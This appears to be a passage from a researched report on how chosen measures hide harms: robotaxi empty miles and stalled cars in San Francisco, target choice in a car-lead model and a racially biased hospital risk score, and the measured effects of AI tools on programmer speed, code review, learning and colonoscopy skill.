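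At that rate, a robotaxi drives about 1.9 miles for each mile it carries a passenger (1 ÷ 0.521). If the passenger would otherwise have driven, the trip nearly doubles the driving, minus any time they would have spent driving around looking for parking. If they would have called an Uber, the robotaxi makes little difference to traffic. If they would have taken a bus that was running anyway, all 1.9 miles are extra. The mileage reports don't show which alternative is most common.

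Zipper also argues that empty miles seem to counteract the companies' safety claims, but they weaken those claims only a little. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is based on all its driving, including empty miles. If its other cities resemble California, dividing by passenger miles alone raises the rate to about 1.3, still roughly a third of the human benchmark of 3.77.

People who follow the industry through charts may not see how far the cars drive empty. Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California’s driverless taxis* sensibly excludes empty driving, because it is meant to show how far people travel in robotaxis. The CPUC reports give more detail, including a figure missing from Waymo's safety page. From July to September 2026, remote staff helped the company's cars in California 161,824 times, about once every 200 miles.

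### Measurements and projections

Some traffic simulations find benefits. *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026) models on-demand shuttles in two areas in and around Atlanta and finds that automated vehicles could cut both the total distance driven and the distance driven empty, especially in larger fleets. Such shuttles save miles by pooling passengers who are going the same way, but Waymo carried only about 1.4 passengers per trip in California, a figure that hardly changed in more than two years.

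*The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma* (Hubbard, 2026) describes another simulation, in which 1,700 robotaxis serve 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco. The cars travel 564,650 kilometres a day if they may not wait at the kerb between rides, and less if they may. A city could therefore have fewer parked cars or fewer moving ones, though the old promise was that it could have both.

| Effect | Evidence | Status |
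|---|---|---|
| Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are empty | Company reports to the state | Measured at today's fleet size |
| Stalled robotaxis block streets | Videos, city officials, firefighters | Observed, but without a public count |
| Households with their own self-driving car drive much more | 43 households with human chauffeurs | Projection from a small experiment |
| A few automated cars can smooth out jams | Cars on a circular track | Projection from a small experiment |
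| Pooled automated shuttles drive fewer miles | Simulation | Projection |
| Roads carry twice as many cars | Calculation from shorter gaps | Projection |

The measured effects are small statewide. Californians drive more than 300 billion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for less than a twentieth of one per cent. Its share must be much higher in central San Francisco, but it is hard to calculate because, as Herger (2026) notes in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, the company does not disclose exact fleet sizes. An average is also of little use for judging the effects of a night when dozens of cars stop in the same place.

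### The gridlock of 4 July 2026

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge was closed, which made it harder to leave the Presidio, the large park at its southern end. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck there in heavy traffic, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of battery and had to be towed. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reported that more than 30 were stuck in the show's only parking area and that the gridlock trapped shuttles run by Muni, the city's public transport service.

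Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicles, told ABC7 San Francisco that a confused car without communications cannot get help. Many people in the area had lost mobile phone signal that night. He also said Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free a hundred cars at once. One request every 200 miles is manageable when spread across a day and a city, so nobody would have foreseen this problem from the average rate.

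Waymo did not cause all of the disruption. *SFMTA Apologizes as Supervisors Call For Hearing* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the city's transport agency apologised for the breakdown of its own bus service. Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, called the stalled Waymos one part of a "stew of bad things". *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) describes an email in which Uber blamed its competitor for blocking key roads. Uber's evidence was that at 9 pm, 66 per cent of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles an hour or less, twice the share on a busy day the previous October. This figure measures how slow the traffic was but does not establish the cause. It is also another measure of delay to cars, and leaves out the people on the trapped buses.

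The year before, Mayor Daniel Lurie had welcomed Waymo onto Market Street, which is closed to private cars. On 16 July he wrote to California's transportation secretary that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough". He wanted companies to show in advance that their cars could handle large crowds, and to share more information with the city. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that he also asked for a working manual override, after public safety staff reportedly tried the existing one without success.

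Mandelman urged the state to consider keeping Waymos off the streets during major events. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that this could work only as a stopgap, because janitors still have to get home at night and emergency room technicians to the hospital. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported other big events, including World Cup matches, and would apply what it learned. On 28 July Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis blocking emergency crews and junctions, according to *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026).

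The CPUC allowed Waymo's expansion to go ahead on 14 August, when it approved an updated safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The plan covered the safety of Waymo's passengers, which doesn't include people on a bus stuck behind a stalled Waymo car.

City officials had worried about blocked streets long before. The city's transport and planning agencies (SFMTA, SFCTA and the San Francisco Planning Department) asked the commission to reconsider its 2023 vote to allow paid driverless rides. They objected that it had set no limit on fleet size and had not required Waymo to report "street interference incidents", although there had already been many. Officials had therefore identified the harm and asked for figures, but the commission had not made the company supply them. Company interests also limit the available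 evidence, because the mileage reports that Abdelhalim used are heavily redacted at the operators' request.

The commission did ask for figures after a power failure on 20 December 2025, when traffic lights in San Francisco went out and Waymo cars stopped in lanes and junctions. A judge at the commission asked how many cars had stopped and for how long, and Waymo (2026) had to respond in January 2026.

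## Choosing what to predict in car loans and hospital care

California changed its measure of traffic harm by passing a law, so anyone who disliked the new measure could read it and object. Developers of a predictive model also decide what to measure when they choose its target, but usually in meetings that outsiders never see. Researchers have closely studied this choice at a company that sells the details of people looking for car loans and in a score that hospitals use to pick patients for extra care.

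### What makes a good lead

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes an American company, under the pseudonym CarCorp, that collects details of people who want to buy a car on credit but have a low credit score or little credit history. CarCorp sells these details, called leads, to car dealers, who contact the borrower and try to arrange a loan. One author worked as a data scientist for CarCorp's parent company for six months in 2017, and the paper draws on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes.

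A project manager wanted to improve lead quality so that dealers would keep paying for the leads. Staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought it depended on the borrower's salary, others on whether the dealer had the car the borrower wanted. They eventually agreed that a good lead was a person likely to get a loan. Dealers had different approval rules, so one dealer might approve a person another had turned down. The task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to lend to them.

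The team needed to know whom dealers had approved in the past to do that. CarCorp processed nearly two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers reported their decisions because they gained little from it. The data scientists said matching was impossible without this information and told the business team to start collecting it. In the meantime, both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

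The team chose to predict credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. A dealer gets a borrower's exact score from a credit bureau. The Fair Credit Reporting Act bars CarCorp from doing the same without the borrower's explicit consent, and borrowers have no reason to consent because CarCorp does not lend money. CarCorp had only approximate score ranges for about 100,000 leads, roughly a tenth of the total, which borrowers had reported or other companies had sold to it. A business analyst described the ranges as "never realistic, but we pay money, and we have this data". Still, the ranges had improved the company's predictions of who would get a loan, so the team asked whether machine learning could fill in the missing 90 per cent.

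Suppliers' credit score ranges did not line up. One might use 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500. According to market research and trade wisdom, borrowers with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the model only had to sort people into those above 500 and those below instead of reconciling all the ranges.

Many people were in the 476 to 525 range, which straddles the line, and these were the borrowers the company most needed to tell apart. The models did barely better than chance. The team tried free tax statistics by zip code, which didn't help. It considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but the data scientist could not tell whether the data would help until the company bought it. Two months later the company halted the project.

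Afterwards the business analyst blamed the nature of the problem. He said it is hard to tell a credit score of 490 from one of 510 because people have good credit for one reason and bad credit for a thousand, most of which no dataset records. His explanation no longer addressed the original question of what makes a good lead.

### What the company could not have learned about borrowers

Passi and Barocas mention that people who need this kind of loan often have trouble negotiating interest rates, but none of CarCorp's targets included the rate. Suppose a dealer lends a woman $12,000 at 24 per cent and repossesses the car a year later. She would have counted as a good lead in the matching version because the dealer approved her, and in the later version because her score was 510. A model could have been perfectly accurate in either version without measuring the harm the loan did to her.

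The threshold would also have caused some mistakes that CarCorp could not see. If the company had stopped sending dealers anyone it placed below 500, it would never have found out whether some dealers would have lent to those people. Better data on dealers' decisions would not have solved this, because dealers would have made no decisions about the people left out.

These harms stayed hypothetical because the project stopped. The staff might eventually have noticed them, but Passi and Barocas report that nobody on the project explicitly debated its ethics.

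Passi and Barocas's main argument is about where the ethical choices in such a project lie. Some lie in the goal, as when American universities use predictions to get the best students for the least financial aid. Instead of giving one poor student a $20,000 scholarship that covers full tuition, a university can offer $5,000 each to four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each pays the remaining $15,000 a year, which brings in $240,000 over four years. Critics can object to that goal without looking at the model.

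At CarCorp, however, the consequences for borrowers changed even though the goal of better leads stayed the same. The matching version would have given nearly everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, but it would have reproduced the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices. The threshold version would have excluded people with scores below 500, even though some dealers may have lent to such people before. But it might also have put borrowers in front of dealers who had previously overlooked people like them. Passi and Barocas don't say which is fairer, because that depends on whether one cares more about people's chances of a loan or about correcting dealers' biases. They conclude that business needs, costs and available data shaped the project much more than anyone's moral beliefs, so people who want fairer systems have to pay attention to these routine decisions.

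This is convincing evidence of where the choices happen, but weaker evidence of how often they cause harm, because it comes mainly from one abandoned project. The researchers do say they saw similar dynamics in other projects at the same company.

### A risk score for patients

The hospital score was very widely used. American hospitals and insurers run care management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals buy software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

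Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used patient risk scores, which press reports identified as Impact Pro from Optum, a subsidiary of the insurance group UnitedHealth. Outsiders normally see only such a product's output, but the researchers had the score's inputs, target and results at one large academic hospital, along with the patients' medical records. Their sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured.

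Each year the software scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines, procedures and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3 per cent for the programme and asked the doctors of those above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients at a given score also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white one to get the same help.

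The reason was that the hospital wanted to know who would need care, but the software predicted how much the health system would spend on each patient in the coming year. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white ones. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including difficulty getting to appointments or taking time off work, mistrust of doctors, and doctors who treat Black patients differently.

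### Changing the target

To find out how much the choice of target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models had the same inputs and differed only in what they predicted. *Avoidable costs* are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Black share of top 3 per cent | Share of all costs in that group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
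|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

The Black share of the patients at the top of the list nearly doubled when the target changed from total costs to illness. A buyer who compared the models on overall performance might still have thought the choice of target unimportant, because each model was best at predicting its own target but had some success with the others.

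News reports usually gave a larger figure, that an unbiased score would raise the Black share of patients identified for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers calculated it by starting with the product's own list and replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They used the illnesses that patients turned out to have that year, which no model could know in advance. The result measures the size of the injustice at that threshold, but the rise from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by retraining a model.

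The effect also occurs outside medicine. *FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) presents a hiring simulator in which the user decides how much a "good" employee needs memory, reasoning, attention and other traits. The simulator trains one model on each definition, using real results from cognitive tests. Models trained on different definitions often select very different proportions of men and women. Because the simulator is a teaching tool with invented definitions, it cannot show how large the effect is at any real employer.

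### Why the accuracy checks looked sound

A careful hospital could have checked the risk score in several ways and found nothing wrong. Its inputs left out race. Black patients made up about 12 per cent of the sample but nearly 18 per cent of the patients whom the score picked out automatically, so a simple count might have suggested that it favoured them. The check that statisticians would have trusted most is *calibration*, which asks whether people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome, whatever group they belong to. In symbols, where R is the score and Y the outcome:

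E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

If Y is cost, the score passes. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. If Y is the number of chronic conditions, the score fails badly under the same formula.

Suppose Ann and Beth each have four chronic illnesses, and each illness costs $2,000 a year to treat. Ann gets treatment for all four, but Beth cannot get enough time off work and gets treatment for only three. Ann costs her insurer $8,000 and Beth costs $6,000. A perfect model predicts exactly those amounts, so its error is zero for both women and for any group they belong to. But a hospital that ranks patients by predicted cost puts Ann ahead of Beth, although they are equally ill. If Beth kept missing a quarter of her treatment, she would need more than five illnesses to match Ann's score.

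Testing the model on a million more patients would not reveal the problem, because their records would have the same gap between illness and spending, and a more accurate model would only reproduce that gap more closely. Passi and Barocas had already made the general point with arrests, which police forces often use as a stand-in for crime. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will have more arrests in both the training data and the test data. When both sets share an error, Passi and Barocas write, "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes". CarCorp had the same problem, since it could only have tested its model against the doubtful credit ranges used to train it. According to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, such errors persist because machine learning practitioners tend to define accuracy as agreement with the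 labels in the data.

Passi and Barocas are right about the test, but other evidence can still expose the error. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by using medical records that depended less on spending. Finding such an error requires someone to state what the model should predict and then look for another measure of it. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a later guide for hospitals, contrasts the risk score with the pulse oximeter, a device that estimates blood oxygen from light passing through the skin and works less well on Black patients. The oximeter estimates the right quantity, so comparing its readings with the true oxygen level reveals its errors. According to the guide, no basic check will reveal that a model has the wrong target.

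The second measure also has faults. The *Playbook* notes that patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, and nobody knows the blood pressure of people who never see one. The barriers that lower spending on Black patients probably also hide some of their illnesses. If so, the real gap at the threshold was more than one condition. The researchers relied less on any one measure by using several, including laboratory results.

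### What the maker and regulators did

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on its own national data from 3,695,943 patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This was an experiment on the manufacturer's data, not a measurement of a product in use, but it required no new data or method. The researchers agreed to continue working with the manufacturer without pay.

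In public, though, Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reported that UnitedHealth thanked the researchers for confirming that "the cost model was highly predictive of cost", which nobody had disputed. The company also said that hospitals should consider the score alongside many other things, most importantly the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

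The study had tested that defence at one hospital, where doctors decided which of the patients flagged by the software to enrol, and found that their judgement corrected only a little of the bias. The enrolled patients were 19.2 per cent Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had drawn names at random from the same score bands and 26.9 per cent if it had taken the patients with the worst predicted health from each band.

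On 25 October 2019 New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, demanding that the company show that the algorithm "is not racially discriminatory" or stop using it (Government Technology). Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to two federal agencies and five large health care companies, asking what they were doing about biased algorithms (Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*). Other firms began checking their products. Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm that sells its own risk models, applied the study's definition of bias to two models for Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, and found no sign of bias. Milliman had an obvious interest in that result, but its test did check whether patients with equal scores were equally sick.

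Federal action has been slower and less specific. In December 2023 the government's health research agency published *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023), a review of evidence sifted from 11,500 citations. In a memo early in 2024, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches*, the agency that runs Medicare told the private insurers offering Medicare plans to make sure, before using an algorithm, that it did not perpetuate or worsen bias. An insurer could compare predicted with actual costs for each racial group and believe it had complied, but the 2019 score would have passed that check.

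Obermeyer told the Senate Finance Committee in February 2024 that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. In that testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) proposed that government insurance programmes refuse to pay for products that claim to predict "health needs" but predict cost, as many did. Developers would have to state what their product predicts, and an independent evaluator would check its accuracy on separate data. Obermeyer has a stake in this because he co-founded a company that evaluates algorithms, though it offers the service free. The proposal would not force anyone to choose a better target, but hospitals could see when they were buying a forecast of spending.

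### Did the available data choose the target?

In both cases, the developers may simply have predicted what they had data on, without a frame guiding the choice. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), based on interviews with 15 data scientists in education and health care, found that they build targets by "making do" with the data they already have, and adjust the problem to fit. Obermeyer gave a similar explanation for the hospital score in his testimony. There is no variable called "future health needs", so developers used one that existed.

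A shortage of data explains much of what happened at CarCorp. The staff asked for dealers' decisions and turned to credit scores only because they could not get them. They then settled on a cut-off of 500, partly because it made the inconsistent score ranges easier to use. But before anybody checked what data there were, the company had decided that a good lead was one a dealer would finance. Passi and Barocas describe the staff looking for dealers' approvals and credit scores, but not for interest rates or repayments. A shortage of data cannot explain why nobody looked for those. The simplest explanation is that dealers paid for the leads and borrowers did not. Since the company's view of the problem matched its commercial interest, the case can't show which mattered more.

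Missing data explains much less about the hospital score. Its inputs already included the diagnoses needed to count a patient's illnesses, and the manufacturer counted them for nearly four million people when the researchers raised the problem. Cost was convenient because every insurance claim lists it as a single number, while a measure of health takes work to assemble. In another project, on emergency departments, the *Playbook* team had doctors and nurses list the conditions they would least want to miss, then translated the list into diagnoses and test results that were already in the records. These showed that the existing triage rules caught those conditions better in white patients than in Black ones.

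Hospitals and insurers run care management programmes partly to save money, and the hospital in the study held contracts that made it responsible for its patients' costs, so predicting total costs may not look like a mistake to such buyers. But a forecast of avoidable costs would have suited their aim better because, according to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management saves money by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, while it increases spending on primary care and help at home. That target was easy to build, and the model trained on it captured 21.5 per cent of avoidable costs in its top group, against 18.7 per cent for the model trained on total costs. It also put about 50 per cent more Black patients in that group.

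The number of other people who made the same choice is also good evidence for a frame. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies built similar tools. Some of these bodies also pay for care, so they had a stake in its cost, but the academics had less reason to care about budgets. However, no planning documents or minutes from the manufacturer show what its developers thought the problem was, so we have to infer their thinking partly from the product.

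Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, which should have been a warning. But nobody had compared that fact with what the scores were predicting, so the harm went unmeasured. Obermeyer and co-authors write in Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it* that the makers, buyers, patients and regulators all missed it.

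Training may be part of the explanation. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, gave 37 graduate students with some background in machine learning a lecture on how design choices lead to harm. The students then chose a field and described a harmful system and its causes. In the group working on organ transplants, some said their model would decide who should receive an organ, while others said it would predict who would receive one. The students had half an hour to answer, and professionals may do better. But Black and colleagues also surveyed research on algorithmic fairness and found that it had concentrated on the statistical model and neglected the earlier step of formulating the problem.

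Everyday words make the step easy to skip. The *Playbook* describes a hypothetical auditor who asks a hospital's population health team which variable its software predicts. The team leader, a little confused by the question, answers "risk." The auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that "risk" means the patient's medical bills over the next year.

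## AI at work judged by productivity

A hospital that buys a forecast of medical bills can mistake it for a forecast of illness. An employer can make a similar mistake with productivity, the usual measure of whether an AI tool is worth having at work. Researchers calculate productivity in several ways, and all of them can miss people who are worse off because of the gain.

The most direct measure of productivity is time per task. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, timed 96 Google software engineers on a complex programming task and estimated that AI features cut the time by about 21 per cent, with a wide margin of error. Output per worker is easier for a company to collect. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites studies finding that, with AI, call-centre staff resolved 15 per cent more customer issues and consultants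 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks. Software companies often count lines of code or *pull requests*, which are sets of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check. The easiest method is to ask people how much time AI saved them. A programmer who finishes a job in three hours, and thinks it would have taken five without AI, reports two hours saved, but nobody can check that estimate because the programmer did the job only with AI.

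All of these figures can improve while someone else does more work. A programmer who produces code in half the time may pass it to a colleague who needs twice as long to read it. The figures also don't show whether the programmer learned anything or worked through dinner. Epoch AI, a research group, tries to correct for padded code by having three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change unaided. This is better than counting lines, but it doesn't measure whether the change was worth making.

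### Programmers who felt faster

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial of AI's effect on programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) fixed the list of tasks first and then measured how long each took. They did not measure the amount of code, because AI can write longer code that does the same thing, or the number of pull requests, because people can split one piece of work into several.

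Sixteen developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and earned $150 an hour. They logged their own hours and recorded their screens. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

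The researchers found that tasks took 19 per cent longer on average when developers could use AI. Before starting, the developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Economics experts had forecast a saving of 39 per cent, and machine learning experts 38 per cent.

The developers were good at predicting which tasks would take longer. They were wrong only about the effect of AI, perhaps because they did each task either with or without it and had to imagine the alternative. Recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it seemed quicker.

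The trial covered a few people working on code they knew extremely well, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 per cent. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to unfamiliar code, small new projects or future models. But there was a large gap between the developers' perceived and measured speed, and the researchers found it because they cared enough about productivity to measure it properly. A company that had only surveyed these developers would have concluded that the tool was a success.

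### METR's later measurements

AI programming tools have improved greatly since early 2025, so the 19 per cent figure does not show their current effect. METR has kept measuring this effect, but has had to change its methods.

| Period | People | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 experienced developers | Tasks assigned at random to AI or no AI | 19 per cent more time with AI |
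| From August 2025 | 10 of the same developers | The same | 18 per cent less time (from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) |
| From August 2025 | 47 new developers | The same | 4 per cent less time (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more) |
| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Survey | Median worker reported 3 times the speed, and 1.4 to 2 times the value |
| August to October 2026 | Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Models improving about twice as fast as before |

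In its update on the second experiment, METR (2026) called the data an unreliable signal. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, supports this view. It found a speed-up of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

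The survey distinguished speed from value. With AI, a researcher can quickly build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, but it may not matter much to the project. METR (2026) examined the seven respondents with the highest estimates, who reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

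The last row measures how quickly a company's models improve. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) puts the estimate at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Readers can check little of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors.

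Anthropic had earlier reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies at least a doubling of each researcher's output, if the code is as good and concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the modelling. There is no longer much doubt that productivity has risen, but the size of the gain still depends heavily on what one counts.

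### Code that somebody has to review

Some of the burden that productivity measures miss falls on the people who check code. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared firms that adopted AI coding tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. They used an analytics company's records, which covered 718 firms and about 700,000 workers up to March 2026.

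After firms adopted coding agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, their programmers wrote 30 per cent more lines of code and submitted 23 per cent more pull requests. But the number of tasks that reached working software did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for changes.

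A manager would be pleased with the agents after looking at pull requests, but unsure whether they had helped after looking at finished work. Chen and Stratton checked the predicted length of each task and found no sign that firms had been tackling bigger tasks, which could have explained the difference. Their estimates average over whole firms, including staff who ignored the tools, so they do not show what the keenest users achieved. Newer agents may also produce code that needs less correction.

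### Learning a new library with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin ran their experiment with support from Anthropic, which sells coding assistants. They wanted to know whether programmers who rely on AI still learn enough to supervise it.

One experiment involved 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once. Half could ask an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions. The others had only instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and was told to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz without AI.

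Anthropic reports that the group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it 67 per cent. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why code fails. The programmers with AI finished in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for those with it, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors helped them learn.

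The choice of task also affected how much faster people worked with AI. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, largely because the others got stuck on Python syntax unrelated to Trio. When the researchers added hints about syntax, most of the advantage disappeared.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on what participants asked the assistant. The four who had it write everything took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent. The seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood took 24 minutes and scored 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may simply have been better learners.

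Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what they remembered a month later. They also did not need Trio for their jobs. Shen and Tamkin expect today's agents to do more damage than a chat assistant because agents require less from the user, but they did not test this.

Other trials have produced conflicting results on whether AI harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. In another set of trials, with 1,222 people in total, assistance lowered unaided scores by about 0.42 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

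### Finding polyps after working with AI

Doctors perform colonoscopies partly to find and remove *adenomas*, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. Software can now analyze the video during the examination and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

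Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI colonoscopy software in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the software on or off according to the date, so the same doctors sometimes worked with it and sometimes without. The study covered 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, for about three months before and after the software was introduced.

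| Period | Software | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the centres had AI | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

When the doctors worked without AI after the change, their adenoma detection rate was six percentage points lower than before. They found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients, but at the earlier rate they would have found them in about 184.

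The table supports opposite conclusions about the software, depending on the comparison. During the same months, doctors' detection rate was 25.3 per cent with the software on and 22.4 per cent with it off. Randomised trials of these systems usually make this comparison, which favours AI. But the doctors' rate was higher before the software arrived than it was afterwards with its help, although that difference may be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in the published trials may come from doctors getting worse on days without AI. This would apply only where the doctors were already used to the software.

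The choice of outcome matters too. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, cites pooled results from more than 30,000 patients in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent, but raised detection of advanced growths only from 11.5 to 12.7 per cent. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per unaided examination was almost the same before and after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been missing mainly small growths, which are less urgent. The study cannot show whether any patient developed cancer as a result.

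The fall has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the gap from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but busier doctors may look less carefully whatever software they have. Rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they were highest at the start, as one would expect if those early figures were partly luck. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of doctors losing skill only in this study.

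### Busier days

Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan, of UC Berkeley's business school, studied a technology company with 200 employees from April to December 2025. Ye regularly watched people work in the office, sat in on meetings and did more than 40 interviews. Ye told Laura Counts in an interview that they had started without a theory about whether AI would reduce work or add to it.

Employees took on jobs that a colleague would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so the pauses in the day began to disappear. They also worked on several tasks at once. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the researchers' example of people writing code by hand while AI generated an alternative version, and adds that the productivity boost in his own work is exhausting.

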